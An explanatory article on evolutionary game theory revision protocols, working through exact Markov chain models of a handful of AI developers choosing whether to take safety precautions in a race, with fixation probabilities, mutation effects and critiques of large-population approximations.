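# Small-population revision protocols as models of how AI developers and agents change strategy

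## Players, strategies and the rules for changing them

A revision protocol is a rule that a player in a repeated game uses to decide when to change strategy and what to change to. For example, a shopkeeper might copy the prices of a more profitable neighbour, or a commuter might compare all the routes to work every few months and take the fastest. The concept is part of evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study natural selection. Economists use the theory to study people who adjust step by step instead of working out the whole game in advance.

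Some researchers use such rules to model competition between AI developers. In their models, each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them to go faster, and occasionally reconsiders that choice. The researchers can then calculate how much of the time the field will take precautions under a given rule. With only a handful of developers, one rule can move the field toward precautions while a very similar rule moves it away from them, so the rules need to be defined carefully.

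### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W rounds for a prize B. A developer who plays Safe moves at speed 1 and needs all W rounds. A developer who plays Unsafe moves at a higher speed s and finishes in W/s rounds, but with probability p suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. The first to finish wins the prize, and developers who tie split it. Each round also brings a small market revenue b, precautions cost a small amount c, and an inspector may catch an Unsafe developer and wipe out its revenue for that round. The symbols π₁₁ to π₂₂ combine these per-round amounts.

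Payoffs are averages per round. Take B = 10,000, W = 100, s = 1.5 and p = 0.9, and drop the small terms:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff in the full model | Without the small terms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/(2W) + π₁₁ | B/(2W) | 50 |
| Safe | Unsafe | π₁₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p) × (sB/W + π₂₁) | (1 − p) × sB/W | 15 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + π₂₂) | (1 − p) × sB/(2W) | 7.5 |

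Two Safe developers tie after 100 rounds and receive 5,000 each, or 50 a round. An Unsafe developer who meets a Safe one collects 10,000 in about 67 rounds, or 150 a round, but has only a 10% chance of keeping it. Dropping the small terms changes the payoffs little. If they are included, using Han and colleagues' values of b = 4, c = 1 and a 50% chance of detection, the four payoffs would be 51, 1.8, 15.12 and 7.65.

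In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone. This game has two equilibria in which everyone plays the same strategy. Against a Safe rival, Safe yields 50 and Unsafe yields 15, so all-Safe is an equilibrium. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe yields 7.5 and Safe yields 0, so all-Unsafe is also an equilibrium, although everyone is worse off there. Game theorists call a game with this ranking of payoffs a stag hunt.

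The all-Unsafe equilibrium depends on the zero in the table, which gives a Safe developer nothing even when its Unsafe rival suffers the setback and drops out. If the Safe developer could carry on and collect the prize in those cases, its payoff would be 0.9 × 100 = 90, and all-Unsafe would no longer be an equilibrium. Han and colleagues also include a third strategy, which starts Safe and then repeats the rival's last move, but two strategies are enough to show how the rules work.

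### From one race to a population

The race is a symmetric game, like rock-paper-scissors. Both players choose from the same list of strategies, and the payoff depends on the choices, not on who makes them.

A population is a set of N players who play such a game with one another repeatedly, for example six developers who each race all the others. N counts everyone who can revise and copy strategies, not just the contestants in a single race. Han and colleagues use a population of 100 developers who race two at a time, so N is 100.

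The population state is the number of players using each strategy, such as two Safe and four Unsafe. Six players with two strategies have seven possible states, from no Safe developers to six. The state fixes everyone's average payoff. With k Safe developers among N,

Safe earns 50 × (k − 1)/(N − 1)

Unsafe earns [15 × k + 7.5 × (N − k − 1)]/(N − 1)

The minus ones are there because no developer races against itself. With two Safe and four Unsafe developers, each Safe developer meets one Safe rival and four Unsafe ones and averages 10. Each Unsafe developer meets two Safe rivals and three Unsafe ones and averages 10.5.

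A revision opportunity is a moment when one player may switch strategies. The economist Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, gives each player an alarm clock that rings at random times. When a clock rings, its owner applies the revision protocol, which uses the current payoffs and state to set the probability of switching to each of the other strategies. If four of six developers are Unsafe, the next clock to ring belongs to an Unsafe developer with probability 4/6.

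Together these elements form a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. If two developers are playing Safe, the number playing Safe after the next revision opportunity can only be one, two or three.

The alarm clock model assumes that a player's chance of revising does not depend on how long ago they last revised, which is often untrue of real projects. *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (Kara, Martins and Arcak, 2022) studies players who must finish a sequence of tasks before they may reconsider their strategy, as a developer halfway through a long training run plausibly must. The number of players using each strategy is then not enough to predict what happens next, so the model also tracks how far along each player is.

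### Five rules

Here u(i) is the payoff of the player's current strategy i, u(j) is the payoff of a candidate strategy j, and [z]₊ equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

Best response is the simplest rule to state. The player looks at every strategy and moves to the one with the highest payoff, given what the others are doing:

probability of choosing j = 1 if u(j) is the highest payoff, otherwise 0

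Logit choice is a noisy version of it. The player favours better strategies but sometimes picks a worse one:

probability of choosing j = exp(u(j)/η) / Σ exp(u(k)/η), summing over all strategies k

The player chooses almost at random when the noise level η is large, and almost always chooses the best response when η is near zero.

Under direct pairwise comparison the player weighs its current strategy against one other. The standard example is the Smith rule, which researchers have used widely to study how drivers choose routes:

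rate of switching from i to j = [u(j) − u(i)]₊

A Smith player switches only to a strategy with a higher payoff, though not necessarily the highest, and it switches faster the more it stands to gain. Kara and Martins (2021), in *Pairwise Comparison Evolutionary Dynamics with Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates*, point out that such a player needs to know only the payoffs of the available strategies, not what anyone else has chosen.

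Proportional imitation looks almost identical:

rate of switching from i to j = x(j) × [u(j) − u(i)]₊

The new factor x(j) is the chance of meeting a player who uses j. The reviser looks at one random opponent and copies that player's strategy only if it earns more than the reviser's own, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

Fermi imitation, the rule that Han and colleagues use, also begins with a random meeting but replaces the cut-off with a smooth curve:

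probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(j) − u(i))))

The formula comes from statistical physics, where β, here called the selection intensity, is an inverse temperature. At β = 0, the player ignores payoffs and copies with probability 0.5. As β grows, the player almost always copies players who earn more and almost never copies those who earn less. At intermediate values, it sometimes copies a player who earns less. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the payoffs. At β = 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more with probability 0.73 and someone who earns 50 more with probability 0.99.

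With two strategies, logit choice and Fermi imitation use the same S-shaped function, with β = 1/η, but they apply it to different pairs of payoffs.

### Copying rivals or weighing one's own options

In the earlier example of six developers, two Safe and four Unsafe, an Unsafe developer earns 10.5 and sees Safe rivals earning 10, so an imitator has no reason to switch. But if that developer did switch to Safe, it would earn 20, because it would race against two Safe rivals, while each current Safe developer races against only one.

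Conversely, a Safe developer earns 10 and sees Unsafe rivals earning 10.5, but would earn only 9 if it switched to Unsafe. The table gives the probability that a developer switches when its clock rings. The direct rules use the payoff the developer itself would get after switching. The Smith rule and proportional imitation divide the payoff difference by 50 so that the result is a valid probability.

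| Rule | Unsafe developer turns Safe | Safe developer turns Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1 | 0 |
| Logit choice (η = 10) | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Smith rule | 0.19 | 0 |
| Proportional imitation | 0 | 0.008 |
| Fermi imitation (β = 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.41 |

With four developers Unsafe and two Safe, the next revision under logit choice adds a Safe developer with probability 0.48 and removes one with probability 0.16. Under Fermi imitation, these probabilities are 0.130 and 0.137. The group therefore moves towards all-Safe under logit choice, but drifts under Fermi imitation, with a slight lean towards all-Unsafe.

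The top three rules differ from the bottom two in two ways. The first is where the candidate strategy comes from. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* contrasts players who pick candidates "from a list" with players who find them by observing opponents. An imitator can adopt only a strategy that somebody is already using. If all six developers are Unsafe, pure imitation keeps them there permanently, whatever the payoff to Safe. Best responders and Smith players also stay, but only because a lone Safe developer gets a payoff of zero. If that payoff were 90, as in the variant above, they would switch to Safe at their first opportunity, while imitators would remain Unsafe. Because imitators can get stuck in this way, modellers usually add mutation, a small chance of switching at random.

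How players find candidate strategies affects how often each strategy is played, even if Safe and Unsafe always pay the same. Six players who choose from a list would spend 20/64 of the time split three against three and only 1/64 of it all playing Safe, because there are 20 ways to split evenly and only one way for everyone to play Safe. For imitators, Sandholm adds one extra player committed to each strategy, so that both are always available to copy. The six original players would then spend one seventh of the time in each of the seven states, which range from zero to six players choosing Safe.

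The rules also differ in whether a player compares its payoff with its rivals' payoffs or with what it would earn by acting differently. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, call the first kind of rule extrinsic and the second intrinsic. Their main intrinsic example is introspection dynamics, in which a randomly chosen player draws one alternative at random, works out what it would earn by switching while everyone else stays put, and switches with a probability given by the Fermi curve. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) applies the same rule to two players, and *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics* (2019) describes a similar rule, in which a player who knows the other's move imagines how it would have done with a different move of its own.

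Foster and colleagues show that players who consider only their own payoffs can behave very differently from players who compare their payoffs with others'. In their public goods game, players may pay into a pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all N players. If r is larger than N, contributors get back more than one unit for each unit they pay in, so contributing is in everyone's own interest. Yet a free-rider still earns more than any contributor, because it gets the same share and pays nothing. Players who compare themselves with others therefore lean towards free-riding. Foster and colleagues prove that under a broad class of extrinsic rules, including Fermi imitation, contributors make up at most half the population on average in the long run, as long as random mutation favours neither action.

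Foster and colleagues computed exact long-run averages for groups of two to eight. Under Fermi imitation, the average exceeded one half in none of 28,000 parameter settings. Under introspection, it exceeded one half in 90 per cent of the settings with r above N. The ceiling of one half under imitation requires every free-rider to out-earn every contributor in every state, so it does not carry over to the AI race, where Safe developers out-earn Unsafe ones once three of the six are Safe. The two protocols diverge because what a rival earns with a strategy is not what the reviser would earn with it, and this also holds in the AI race.

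In a symmetric game that gap closes as the population grows. In the race, a new Safe developer would get 50/(N − 1) more than existing Safe developers earn, which is 10 for six developers and about 0.5 for a hundred. Textbook versions of the direct rules were written for large populations, so they leave out this difference and use each strategy's current payoff. Under the textbook Smith rule, Unsafe developers in the six-developer race would compare 10.5 with 10 and not switch. Sandholm calls players "clever" when they allow for their own effect on the state, which changes the direction of movement when there are only six players.

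The standard a player uses to judge a candidate strategy need not depend on where the candidate came from. A company could get an idea from a competitor and then assess whether it would benefit from adopting it. Sandholm also analyses such mixed rules, in which clever players take their candidates from opponents.

### Two meanings of "pairwise comparison"

"Pairwise comparison" means a direct rule in economics and control engineering, but imitation in biology and physics. Kara and colleagues use the term for players who compare the payoffs of two strategies and switch only to the better one, as under the Smith rule. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, gave the name to a process in which two random individuals compare payoffs and one may adopt the other's strategy, with a probability given by the Fermi curve. *Universality of weak selection*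 (2010) widens the term to any rule for imitation based on the payoff difference, whether the curve is linear or Fermi.

In economics, a pairwise comparison is between two strategies, while in biology it is between two individuals. Han and colleagues use "pairwise comparison rule" in the biologists' sense, so a reader from economics could easily mistake their developers for players who weigh up their own options.

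"Best response" is also used loosely. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), another model of AI governance built on Fermi imitation, states that the process becomes the best-response dynamic when selection intensity goes to infinity. That does not hold for the six developers. At infinite intensity, a Safe imitator earning 10 always copies an Unsafe rival earning 10.5, and an Unsafe imitator never copies a Safe one. Under best response, the Safe developer would stay Safe and the Unsafe one would switch. The difference is greater with only two developers. The Unsafe one earns 15 and its Safe rival nothing, so the Unsafe one would not imitate its rival, though switching to Safe would raise its own payoff from 15 to 50.

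### Why the theory prefers a crowd

Economists designed most of these tools for traffic, markets and other settings with very many participants. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, lists the usual assumptions that players are numerous, individually small and anonymous, which means that a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each strategy, not on which others do.

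A large population averages out luck, so a differential equation can approximate the random chain. It also makes simple rules more believable. Sandholm argues that the older approach, in which players understand the whole game and correctly foresee one another's moves, demands too much when there are many participants. Under simple rules, each player is small enough to ignore its own effect on the state, and because players are anonymous, the whole population can be described by how many use each strategy.

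A field of about six leading AI companies fits none of these assumptions well. When one company switches strategy, the state moves by a sixth and the other five companies' payoffs change. The companies also know one another by name and differ in money, computing power and products, so it matters which rival a company races. A model that included these differences would have to record which strategy each company uses. Foster and colleagues set up their chain this way. With six players and two strategies, it has 64 states, compared with seven if it only counted how many players use each strategy.

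Such a chain is still small enough to solve exactly, so the mathematics works with few players. The behavioural assumption is harder to justify then. Six companies can study each other closely, guess how rivals will react to a move, and negotiate, but all five rules assume that each player treats the others' current behaviour as fixed and looks no further than its next switch.

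## The exact Markov chain for a handful of players

Suppose five developers all race one another, with the same payoffs as before: 50 for Safe against Safe, 0 for Safe against Unsafe, 15 for Unsafe against Safe and 7.5 for Unsafe against Unsafe. The state is the number of Safe developers, k, so the chain has six states. Because k changes by at most one at a time, this is a birth-death chain, and it is small enough to solve with a pocket calculator.

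### Transition probabilities

For k to rise under Fermi imitation, the clock that rings must belong to an Unsafe developer, who must then meet a Safe one and copy it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives

P(k → k + 1) = (5 − k)/5 × k/4 × 1/(1 + exp(−β × (Safe payoff − Unsafe payoff)))

The probability of a fall has the same form, with k/5 × (5 − k)/4 in front and the sign of the payoff difference reversed. At β = 0.1 the chain looks like this:

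| Safe developers | Safe earns | Unsafe earns | Chance of one more Safe | Chance of one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 9.375 | 0.056 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 0.159 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 25 | 13.125 | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 15 | 0.181 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 50 | – | 0 | 0 |

The state stays the same with the remaining probability. States 0 and 5 are absorbing because an imitator in a uniform population has nobody different to copy. Both can be reached from every mixed state, so without mutation the group is certain to end up either all-Safe or all-Unsafe.

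Traulsen and colleagues, and later Han and colleagues, draw both the reviser and the model from the whole population, so they divide by N twice. With five developers, this multiplies the probability of each move by four fifths. The chain runs more slowly but ends up in the same states with the same probabilities.

### The fixation formula

Write φ(k) for the probability that the group ends all-Safe when it starts with k Safe developers. Then φ(0) = 0 and φ(5) = 1. In between, φ(k) must equal the average of φ over the states the chain may occupy one step later, weighted by their probabilities. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in a review titled *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, rearrange that condition into a rule linking each increase in φ to the one before it:

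φ(k + 1) − φ(k) = γ(k) × [φ(k) − φ(k − 1)], where γ(k) = P(k → k − 1)/P(k → k + 1)

The first increase is φ(1) itself, the second is γ(1) × φ(1), the third is γ(1) × γ(2) × φ(1), and so on. All the increases together take φ from 0 to 1, so they sum to 1. Solving for φ(1) gives the fixation probability of a single Safe developer:

φ(1) = 1 / (1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + ... + γ(1)γ(2)···γ(N − 1))

Under Fermi imitation, the chances of meeting cancel, so γ(k) = exp(−β × (Safe payoff − Unsafe payoff)). For the five developers, the four values of γ(k) are 2.554, 0.882, 0.305 and 0.105, and their running products are 2.554, 2.254, 0.687 and 0.072. The sum of these products plus 1 is 6.567, so one Safe developer converts the other four from Unsafe with probability 1/6.567, or 0.152.

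For a single Unsafe developer among four Safe ones, the fixation probability is φ(1) times the last of those products, or 0.152 × 0.072 = 0.011. If payoffs did not matter, a single newcomer of either type would take over with probability 0.2, so both do worse than under blind copying. The hardest step for Safe is the first, from one developer to two. The chance of ending all-Safe is 0.152 from one Safe developer, 0.54 from two and 0.88 from three.

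The product of all the γs therefore decides which newcomer has the better odds. Here it equals exp(−β × 26.25), where 26.25 is the sum of the payoff differences across the four mixed states. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, state the same comparison in terms of the payoffs. If a and b are what Safe earns against Safe and Unsafe, and c and d are what Unsafe earns against them, Safe is the more common strategy when

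a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2)

With five developers the left side is 150 and the right side is 97.5, and half the difference is 26.25. Antal and colleagues prove that this inequality determines which strategy is more common in a wide class of birth-death processes, at any mutation rate and any intensity of selection. Safe's lead at N = 5 therefore does not depend on the choice of β = 0.1. With three developers, however, the inequality narrowly reverses (50 against 52.5).

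The size of the lead does depend on β, and the effect of a given β depends on how payoffs are calculated. Traulsen and colleagues sum a player's payoffs over all its opponents, while Han and colleagues average them. With five developers, summing makes every payoff difference four times as large, which has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.4. A lone Safe developer's chance of converting the rest then falls from 0.152 to 0.014. A lone Unsafe developer's chance falls much further, to less than one in a million. Stronger selection therefore makes it harder for safety to spread from a single developer, but much harder for unsafe behavior to take over once everyone is safe.

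### Adding mutation

Without mutation, the chain has no single long-run distribution, because where it ends depends on where it began. *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) describes the standard fix, in which a reviser imitates as before with probability 1 − ε and picks another strategy at random with probability ε. With only two strategies, a reviser that mutates always switches to the other one.

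Every state can now lead to every other, and the stationary distribution follows from a simple balance. Over a long run the chain must cross from k to k + 1 as often as it crosses back, give or take one. Hence

share of time at k + 1 / share of time at k = P(k → k + 1) / P(k + 1 → k)

With ε = 0.01, the chain leaves all-Unsafe with probability 0.01 per revision and returns to it from one Safe developer with probability 0.144, so it spends 0.069 times as long with one Safe developer as with none. Repeating this for each pair of neighbouring states up to k = 5 and scaling the shares to sum to 1 gives 8.2% of the time all-Unsafe, 85.7% all-Safe, 4.7% with one Unsafe developer, and about 1.4% in the other three states combined.

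As ε shrinks further, the mixed states all but disappear. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that in this limit one can replace the full chain with a much smaller one that has a single state per strategy. The probability of jumping from "everyone plays i" to "everyone plays j" is the chance that a j-mutant appears times the chance that it takes over. With two strategies and equal mutation rates, the long-run share of all-Safe is

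0.152 / (0.152 + 0.011) = 93%

Researchers use this shortcut because the full chain grows quickly. For Han and colleagues' 100 developers with three strategies, it reduces the number of states from 5,151 to three. Modellers still rely on it. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), for example, combines the same Fermi rule, fixation formula and small chain.

The 93% also assumes that Safe developers try Unsafe as often as Unsafe developers try Safe. Fudenberg and Imhof point out that the ratio of mutation rates affects the answer however rare mutations become. If Safe developers were ten times as likely to try cutting corners as Unsafe ones were to try precautions, the share of all-Safe would drop to 58% with the same payoffs and β. It seems at least plausible that real developers become careless more easily than they become careful, but a model with a single mutation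 rate assumes they don't.

### When developers weigh their own options

If the same five developers use noiseless best response instead of Fermi imitation, the probability that one Safe developer converts the four Unsafe ones rises from 0.152 to 0.8.

The outcome depends on whose clock rings first. With probability 4/5 it is an Unsafe developer's, which is earning 9.375. If it switched to Safe, it would earn 50 against its one Safe rival and nothing against the three Unsafe ones, an average of 12.5, so it switches. Once two developers are Safe, every Unsafe developer gains by switching and no Safe one gains by leaving, so the group is certain to end all-Safe. With probability 1/5 the first clock to ring is that of the lone Safe developer, which is earning nothing and would earn 7.5 as Unsafe, so it switches and the group returns to all-Unsafe.

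An Unsafe imitator in the same position compares its own 9.375 with the Safe developer's 0, and 0 is a poor advertisement for safety.

Direct pairwise comparison gives a similar result, but the size of the gain now affects the odds. Under the Smith rule, each of the four Unsafe developers switches at a rate of 12.5 − 9.375 = 3.125, for a total rate of 12.5. The Safe developer switches back at a rate of 7.5. The probability that a second developer switches to Safe before the first switches back is therefore 12.5/(12.5 + 7.5) = 0.625, and after that the group can only move towards all-Safe.

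Under proportional imitation, players never copy someone who earns less. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) treats this rule as the archetype of imitation and credits it to Helbing. A lone Safe developer earns less than the others, so the number of Safe developers can only fall from one to zero. When there are two, they earn 12.5 against the others' 11.25, and their number can only rise. *Universality of weak selection* describes such a process as random in its timing but "deterministic in direction".

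The table also shows the long-run shares with a mutation rate of 1%. As before, the Smith rule and proportional imitation divide payoff differences by 50.

| Rule | One Safe among four Unsafe takes over | One Unsafe among four Safe takes over | Time all-Safe | Time all-Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.80 | 0 | 95.1% | under 0.01% |
| Smith rule | 0.625 | 0 | 93.1% | under 0.01% |
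| Proportional imitation | 0 | 0 | 87.7% | 0.9% |
| Fermi imitation (β = 0.1) | 0.152 | 0.011 | 85.7% | 8.2% |

In the row for proportional imitation, the group is all-Safe most of the time, even though a lone newcomer of either type can never take over, because mutations can accumulate. From all-Unsafe, two developers must turn Safe by mutation before imitation can convert the rest, whereas from all-Safe, four must turn Unsafe. Fudenberg and Imhof's small chain misses this difference because it allows only one mutation at a time. Both of its jump probabilities are zero, so any split between the two states satisfies its equations, and their theorem explicitly excludes such cases. Only the full chain determines the split, which approaches 100% all-Safe as mutations become rarer, though the group may wait a very long time for the two mutations it needs to leave all-Unsafe.

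All-Safe is the most common state in the long run under all four rules, so an author interested only in that result could use any of them. The rules differ far more in how often the group gets stuck at all-Unsafe and how easily one careful developer can get it out, which a regulator would probably care about more.

The two direct rules have high success rates because they assume "clever" players, who take their own switch into account. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, notes that his results would hold without this assumption, but those results concern behavior as the population grows and the noise vanishes. With five developers, dropping the assumption cuts the lone Safe developer's chance of success from 0.8 or 0.625 to zero. This illustrates the warning in the textbook chapter *Part V. Agent-based models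 vs ODE models* that such dynamics can be very sensitive to "seemingly unimportant details".

Logit choice needs no mutation, because a logit player picks every available strategy with some positive probability. *Building a Sovereign Benchmark The Limits of Private Coordination* (2026) uses that property in a model of institutions deciding whether to adopt a benchmark, where neither choice can die out for good. The model also has a potential, which is a number attached to each state that changes by exactly the reviser's own gain. The race has one too. Starting from 0 at all-Unsafe, it runs −7.5, −4.375, 9.375, 33.75 and 68.75 as developers turn Safe one by one. The long-run share of each state is then proportional to

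(number of ways to choose which k developers are Safe) × exp(potential/η)

Under the logit rule with η = 10, the counterpart of β = 0.1, the five developers spend 84% of the time all-Safe, 13% with one Unsafe developer and less than 0.1% all-Unsafe. Under Fermi imitation with a 1% mutation rate, they spend 8.2% of the time all-Unsafe. Logit players make more small departures from all-Safe but almost never get stuck in all-Unsafe.

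### Kehagias's chains for repeated games

Kehagias (2025), in *Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players*, builds chains of this kind for three strategies and calls the work a preliminary exploration, with proofs to follow. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, players choose among always cooperating (AllC), always defecting (AllD) and Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. Everyone plays everyone else, and then one randomly chosen player revises their strategy. The state records how many players use each strategy, so there are 10 states for 3 players, 136 for 15 and 1,891 for 60.

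In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each match lasts 1,000 rounds. Players each get 3 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. AllD therefore scores 4,000 in a match against AllC but only 2,002 against Tit for Tat, which it can exploit only once.

Kehagias runs a protocol that he calls best response with 3, 12, 15, 30 and 60 players. For 15 players he also tries pairwise comparison, a proportional version of it, comparison with the average payoff, and logit. Under "best response" the group always ends with everyone using one strategy. Rearranged, his Proposition 3.1 shows that while any defectors remain, and provided that matches last more than 2N rounds, Tit for Tat earns the most if its users outnumber the unconditional cooperators (AllC) by at least two, and unconditional defection (AllD) earns the most otherwise. The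 payoffs confirm this condition. AllC players hinder cooperation here because they raise the defectors' payoffs. In a separate run with 30 players, raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.8 shrinks the set of starting points that lead to all-AllD.

Proposition 3.2 is meant to list the starting states from which defection is sure to die out, but the printed condition is wrong. It includes every state in which twice the number of AllC players plus the number of AllD players is less than N + 1. The all-AllD state meets this condition because its sum is N, yet the same proposition correctly lists that state as absorbing. A state with two defectors and one Tit for Tat player also meets the condition. The defectors earn 4,002 each and the Tit for Tat player earns 3,998, so the Tit for Tat player copies them and defection takes over. Replacing N + 1 with N − 1, as Proposition 3.1 implies,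 corrects the statement. Under the corrected condition, Tit for Tat leads from the start, and each revision can only strengthen its position until the defectors are gone.

The Stag Hunt pays 10 a round for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection, 8 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for cooperating against a defector. Kehagias uses 15 players and presents the results as diagrams, but the payoffs show how much Tit for Tat matters. If the other players are all AllD, AllC players earn more than defectors only when there are at least 11 of them, whereas two Tit for Tat players are enough in matches of 1,000 rounds.

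Kehagias runs Rock-Paper-Scissors under "best response" with eight group sizes from 3 to 75. He finds that only the uniform states are absorbing and concludes that everyone must eventually choose the same strategy. The conclusion is right, but it needs a further argument, because a chain can also circulate forever among several non-absorbing states. Suppose Paper currently earns the most. Each Scissors player who switches to Paper raises the payoffs of Paper and Scissors equally and lowers Rock's, so Paper keeps its lead, and a run of such switches can eliminate Scissors. Paper then beats Rock, so any remaining Rock players can switch to Paper too. Because a run like this is possible from every mixed state, it eventually happens.

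A more serious difficulty is that Kehagias's "best response" is a form of imitation, in which the reviser copies whichever player earned the most. Three AllC players each earn 6,000, and any one of them could earn 8,000 by defecting. A best responder would do so immediately, but Kehagias's players stay with AllC because there is no defector to copy. This is the only reason all-AllC counts as absorbing. With genuine best response and ties broken at random, all-AllD is the only absorbing state for three players, and every starting point eventually leads there, even three Tit for Tat players. Without defectors, AllC earns the same as Tit for Tat, so one player may switch to AllC, and another can then earn 6,002 instead of 6,000 by defecting.

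The other four protocols compare strategies by the total payoff of all their users. Suppose that 14 of 15 players use AllC and one uses AllD. Each cooperator earns 13 × 3,000 + 1,000 = 40,000 and the defector earns 14 × 4,000 = 56,000, but the totals are 560,000 for AllC and 56,000 for AllD. Under pairwise comparison, the defector therefore switches to AllC even though it has the highest payoff in the group. When only these two strategies are present, a defector always earns 16,000 more than a cooperator, but AllC has the larger total until there are six defectors. Using totals would also change the AI race. With two Safe and three Unsafe developers, Safe earns more per developer (12.5 against 11.25) but less in total (25 against 33.75), so the group would move towards all-Unsafe.

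Summing one player's payoffs over their matches, as Traulsen and colleagues do, only rescales β when N is fixed, but summing payoffs over everyone who uses a strategy rewards the strategy for having more users. It also makes it harder to interpret Kehagias's finding that the transition diagram changes significantly with the protocol. His "best response" rule uses individual payoffs and his other rules use totals, so some of the change may come from how payoffs are counted.

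Logit can revive an extinct strategy, although Kehagias remarks that none of his protocols can. An unused strategy has a total payoff of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so a reviser always has some chance of choosing it. That chance depends on the noise level η, which Kehagias does not report. With 15 AllC players, a reviser switches to AllD about 0.2% of the time at η = 100,000 and practically never at η = 10,000. His remark holds for pairwise comparison in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt only because all payoffs in those games are positive. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where losers have negative totals, a Rock player in a group with no Scissors players would adopt Scissors a third of the time.

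The same formulas cast doubt on another reported result, that the four other protocols create many more absorbing states in the 15-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The logit chain has no absorbing states, since every strategy can always return. Under the other three protocols, a mixed group could be stuck only if all the strategies in use had equal totals, and no mix of 15 players produces such a tie with these payoffs. The extra states may come from the software, because a programmer has to decide how to handle two cases. The two pairwise rules divide zero by zero for players who already use the leading strategy, and the printed transition formula leaves out the probability that nothing changes.

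## When large-population and rare-mutation approximations fail

With five developers, we can use the exact chain and don't need to approximate. But most general results about revision protocols rely on one of two approximations. The first lets the number of players grow until chance effects average out, and the second makes mutations so rare that everyone almost always uses the same strategy. This section covers how large the population must be, and how rare the mutations, for these approximations to work.

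### The mean dynamic over a fixed time

The mean dynamic is the differential equation that describes the expected motion of the population shares. For the race, let x be the share of Safe developers. In a very large population Safe earns 50x and Unsafe earns 15x + 7.5(1 − x), so Safe's advantage is 42.5x − 7.5. Under Fermi imitation, subtracting the expected flow out of Safe from the expected flow into it gives

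dx/dt = x(1 − x) × tanh(β(42.5x − 7.5)/2)

Each developer revises its strategy once per unit of time on average. Because tanh has the same sign as its argument, the Safe share rises when it is above 7.5/42.5, or 17.6%, and falls when it is below that.

One Safe developer among five is a share of 20%, so the equation predicts that safety will spread to everyone, whereas the exact chain gives this a 15.2% chance. Part of the gap arises because the equation assigns a lone Safe developer a payoff of 50 × 0.2 = 10, as if it could race against itself, when it actually earns nothing. Even with the equation's payoffs, the chance would be only 43%. The rest of the gap comes from randomness, which the equation leaves out.

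Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, proved how quickly luck stops mattering as N grows. For large enough N,

probability of straying from the mean dynamic by ε or more before time T ≤ 2m × exp(−ε²cN)

- ε is the largest gap that one is willing to tolerate in any strategy's share. (It is a distance here, not a mutation rate.)
- T is the time horizon, which stays fixed while N grows.
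- m is the number of strategies minus the number of separate populations, so it is 1 for Safe and Unsafe in a single population.
- c is a positive constant that depends on the game, the protocol and T, but not on N.

The constant is in the appendix to their proof:

c = exp(−2λT) / (8T(√2 + ‖F‖)²)

Here λ is the Lipschitz constant of the mean dynamic, which measures how sharply its speed can change between neighbouring states, and ‖F‖ is the dynamic's greatest speed. In the proof, N is "large enough" when N ≥ (4λT/ε) × exp(λT).

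For the race at β = 0.1, λ is about 0.94 and ‖F‖ about 0.25, which makes c about 0.0069 over one revision per developer. With five developers, shares move in steps of 0.2, so 0.2 is the smallest gap worth considering. The proof requires at least 49 developers for a gap of this size. Using the formula with N = 5 anyway gives a bound of 1.997, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 at about 2,500 developers and below 5% at about 13,000. If the horizon doubles to two revisions per developer, getting the bound below 5% takes about 175,000 developers.

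For five players, the bound is uninformative whatever the game. Over one revision per player, c is at most 1/16, and even at that value the bound on the probability of straying by 100 percentage points is 1.46, which is above 1 and so rules nothing out.

Kara and Martins (2023), in *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability*, derive a bound with undergraduate mathematics. They use the variance of the random path to bound how far it strays from its average, then bound how far that average strays from the differential equation. Every constant is explicit, and they present this as making the result more accessible, not stronger. The main term of their bound shrinks like 1/N instead of exponentially. For the race, with the same gap and horizon, that term is about 3,300/N, or more than 600 for five developers. Their theorem also requires a minimum N,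 which here is well over 100,000.

Both bounds are very cautious, so their failure at N = 5 doesn't prove that the approximation is bad there, but the chain's behavior shows that it is. Starting from two Safe developers among five, the mean dynamic raises the Safe share from 40% to about 53% over five revisions. The actual share strays from this path by at least 20 percentage points in 59% of cases. With 100 developers and the same starting share, that figure is below 1%, according to a rough calculation from the chain's variance. The mean dynamic is therefore a decent short-run approximation for 100 developers but a poor one for five.

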